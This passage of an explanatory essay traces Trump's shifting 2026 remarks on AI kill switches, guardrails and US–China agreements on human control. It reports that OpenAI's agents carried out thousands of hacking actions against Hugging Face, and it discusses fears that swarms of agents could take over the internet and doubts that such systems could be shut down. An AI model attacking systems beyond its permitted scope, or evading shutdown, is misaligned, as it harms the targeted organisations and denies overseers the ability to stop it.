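Trump next spoke about AI controls on 29 July, after the break-in at Hugging Face. In an analysis it had just published, the company counted 17,600 hacking actions by OpenAI's models over five days. A reporter from the *Daily Signal*, a conservative news site, asked Trump about controls, and he answered, "We're looking at controls".

According to Mitchell, Trump went on to say that America was leading China by a lot, that China had "virtually no controls", and that "we have to be careful in both ways". He did not want to restrict the companies so much that America would "come in second to China". He also said he knew many of the people who ran them and didn't want to stop them from doing great work. Jensen Huang of NVIDIA, one of those people, was in the room.

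Trump said a little more here than he had to Bartiromo. He mentioned a drawback on each side, and "we're looking" suggests that someone in the government was working on it. That work was most likely the voluntary testing framework, which the June order had required within 60 days. Officials finished the framework at about that time, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026), and on 4 August the White House met AI companies to discuss it. Gioino (2026) reports in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* that it dealt with testing models for cybersecurity risk. The deadline was set before the break-in, so the framework is poor evidence that the break-in had changed Trump's mind.

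### "A little gear"

By early September Trump was talking as if AI would be easy to stop. Scribner quoted him on 10 September as saying that "we always have something to stop them", and then, "We'll have a little gear. Boom." He acted out using it, saying, "I really don't like that robot."

Scribner took this as a hint at kill-switch technology, but gives neither the date nor the occasion of the remark. It is the closest Trump came to describing a kill switch. He seems to have been picturing a robot with a part somebody could trigger, like the factory switch. Because he was joking, it is hard to tell whether he knew that a model running on thousands of servers has no such part. He also sounded more confident than in April, when he told Bartiromo that there should be a way to stop AI agents. This time he assumed that there would be one.

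### The reply to Amodei

On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower AI development, citing the break-in at Hugging Face and AI's growing ability to help build its successors. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet. Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", directly answering the argument Trump had been making since May.

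Trump was in Ireland that weekend. On Sunday he said "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen, according to *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026). *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns* (Hagstrom, 2026) reports that he insisted AI would bring "more good than bad".

Trump gave his fullest reply on Monday in posts on his social network. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’* (2026) reports that he named Amodei and added "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!". He also wrote that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, according to Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*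 (2026).

In that last claim, Trump was probably referring to the June shutdown, and perhaps also to the Pentagon's quarrel with the company. If so, he was presenting the use of something like a kill switch as an achievement in the same posts in which he rejected guardrails. These positions are consistent if he objected to rules that would bind him or the companies in advance, but not to a president stepping in when he saw fit.

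However, a president is a poor guardrail without some legal power to act, and in June the government had only a doubtful reading of export law to rely on. A president also has to hear about the danger in time. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 9 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not disclose its part until 21 July.

Later that Monday, Trump phoned Jensen Huang while Huang was speaking on a panel, and Huang took the call in front of the audience. "The robots will not be taking over," Trump said. "The whole thing is a hoax." He blamed the opposition to AI on "political people" and possibly China. *'Robots Will Not Be Taking Over'* (Nair, 2026) also reports that he said people would have to go ahead "prudently".

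"Hoax" is the hardest of Trump's words to reconcile with a kill switch, but he was talking about robots taking over the world. In April he and Bartiromo had discussed criminals and banks, and someone can consistently dismiss the first danger and take the second seriously. The Hugging Face break-in doesn't fit that distinction well, since it was neither a takeover nor the work of criminals, and Trump's answer in July suggests he had thought it worth some controls.

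A week later, on 21 September, Trump insisted that robots would not be attacking people any time soon, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026).

On 29 September Trump met AI executives, including Amodei, Musk and Jeff Bezos of Amazon, and used the phrase "tremendous self-regulation". This fits the voluntary framework much better than a power to order shutdowns, because companies that regulate themselves also decide when to shut down their own systems. Afterwards he spoke to reporters about common ground, and one began to ask about his having called AI a hoax. Staff then moved the press out of the room. Wilkins (2026), in *Trump Handlers Cut Event*, thinks they were avoiding the question. He also says the event was already winding down, so the removal shows little about how Trump would have answered.

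### Guardrails with China

In his September post, Altman had asked for the government's help with international coordination in particular. Trump had spent the year treating China as a rival to beat. On 4 May, two weeks before he expected to see President Xi Jinping, he said at a small-business event at the White House that "We're leading China in AI" and that he would tell Xi so, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says AI will probably kill jobs* (2026).

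After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could help stop an AI system. If an agent on a Chinese company's servers were attacking an American bank, an order from Washington couldn't shut it down, but an American official could ask Beijing to have it shut down. This would work only if the Chinese government were willing to help.

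Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not say what these were. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Bessent described a more definite agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither side's written statements after the talks included this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

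China's phrase comes closer to a kill switch than Trump's, since people can hardly control a system they can't stop. But it is a principle that doesn't commit anyone to building anything. Bessent's version would apply to weapons, not to an out-of-control AI agent in a bank's systems. Until one of the governments publishes terms, the safest conclusion is that both were willing to say publicly that AI needs some limits.

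Trump talked of joint guardrails just two months after he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a president. The change is smaller than it looks, because a limit on both countries need not endanger America's lead the way a limit on American companies alone could.

### After the midterms

Before the November elections, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost Congress. Democrats then won both chambers. His threat was about Democratic legislation in general, not AI. Giella suggested that Trump might have to reconsider the threat for AI, one of the few subjects on which the parties sometimes agree. The AI Kill Switch Act, for instance, has a Republican co-author. Overriding a veto of the bill would take two thirds of the votes in each chamber, probably including those of many Republicans.

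Trump had apparently not said by early December whether he would sign that or any other shutdown bill. His officials played down the need for urgency. After a run of failures at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN, the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, said an investigation had found no cyberattack. Vice President JD Vance told Fox News, "We don't see a crisis coming down", but added that the government had to be prepared for everything.

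Trump would have one reason to sign the AI Kill Switch Act, because it would give the shutdown power to a member of his cabinet. That should suit a president who sees himself as the guardrail. But the act would also put more limits on that power than export law did in June.

### Three explanations

Trump agreed in April that there should be a kill switch, and by September he was calling the fear of an AI takeover a hoax. A single change of mind doesn't explain his record, though. He refused an order in May, signed it in June, considered controls in July, rejected guardrails in September and announced joint ones in November. He would have had to change his mind four times in seven months, and the changes don't match events well. His most dismissive remarks came after the Hugging Face break-in, which was the best new evidence of danger all year.

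Another explanation is that he told people what they wanted to hear. He agreed with Bartiromo, who was worried, and told Huang, who sells the chips, that there was nothing to fear. After an afternoon with Amodei and Musk, he talked about common ground. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue something similar about his decisions, writing that AI policy depended on "whomever the president happened to talk to last". The May cancellation is good evidence for this, since a few phone calls undid weeks of work.

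But Trump wrote the posts of 14 September unprompted, and they contain some of his strongest language. He also did not always go along with his audience. With Huang in the room, he told a reporter that he was looking at controls, and he used the word "prudently" on the phone with Huang.

The third possibility is that he held one view throughout, that controls are acceptable as long as they do not make America lose its lead over China. He brought up China or the lead in April, May, July and September, whether he was accepting a control or refusing one. This view also explains better than the other theories why he refused an order with a 90-day review but signed one with a 30-day review, and why he was more willing to accept guardrails once China would share them.

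The June order barred foreigners, and officials feared that Chinese military intelligence would get the models. It also took America's most capable public model off the market for more than two weeks, but that loss to Americans was a side effect, so the shutdown is weaker evidence than it seems against the view that Trump cared about America's lead in AI. Knowing that he cared about the lead was still not enough to predict whether he would sign in May, because almost any safeguard causes some delay and he never said how much would be too much.

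The steady view best explains what Trump did, and the wish to please explains much of how he talked. On either reading, his April answer had little effect. Mythos and the officials and executives it alarmed set off the debate over testing. Neither the May draft nor the order Trump signed gave anyone the kill switch he had said there should be.
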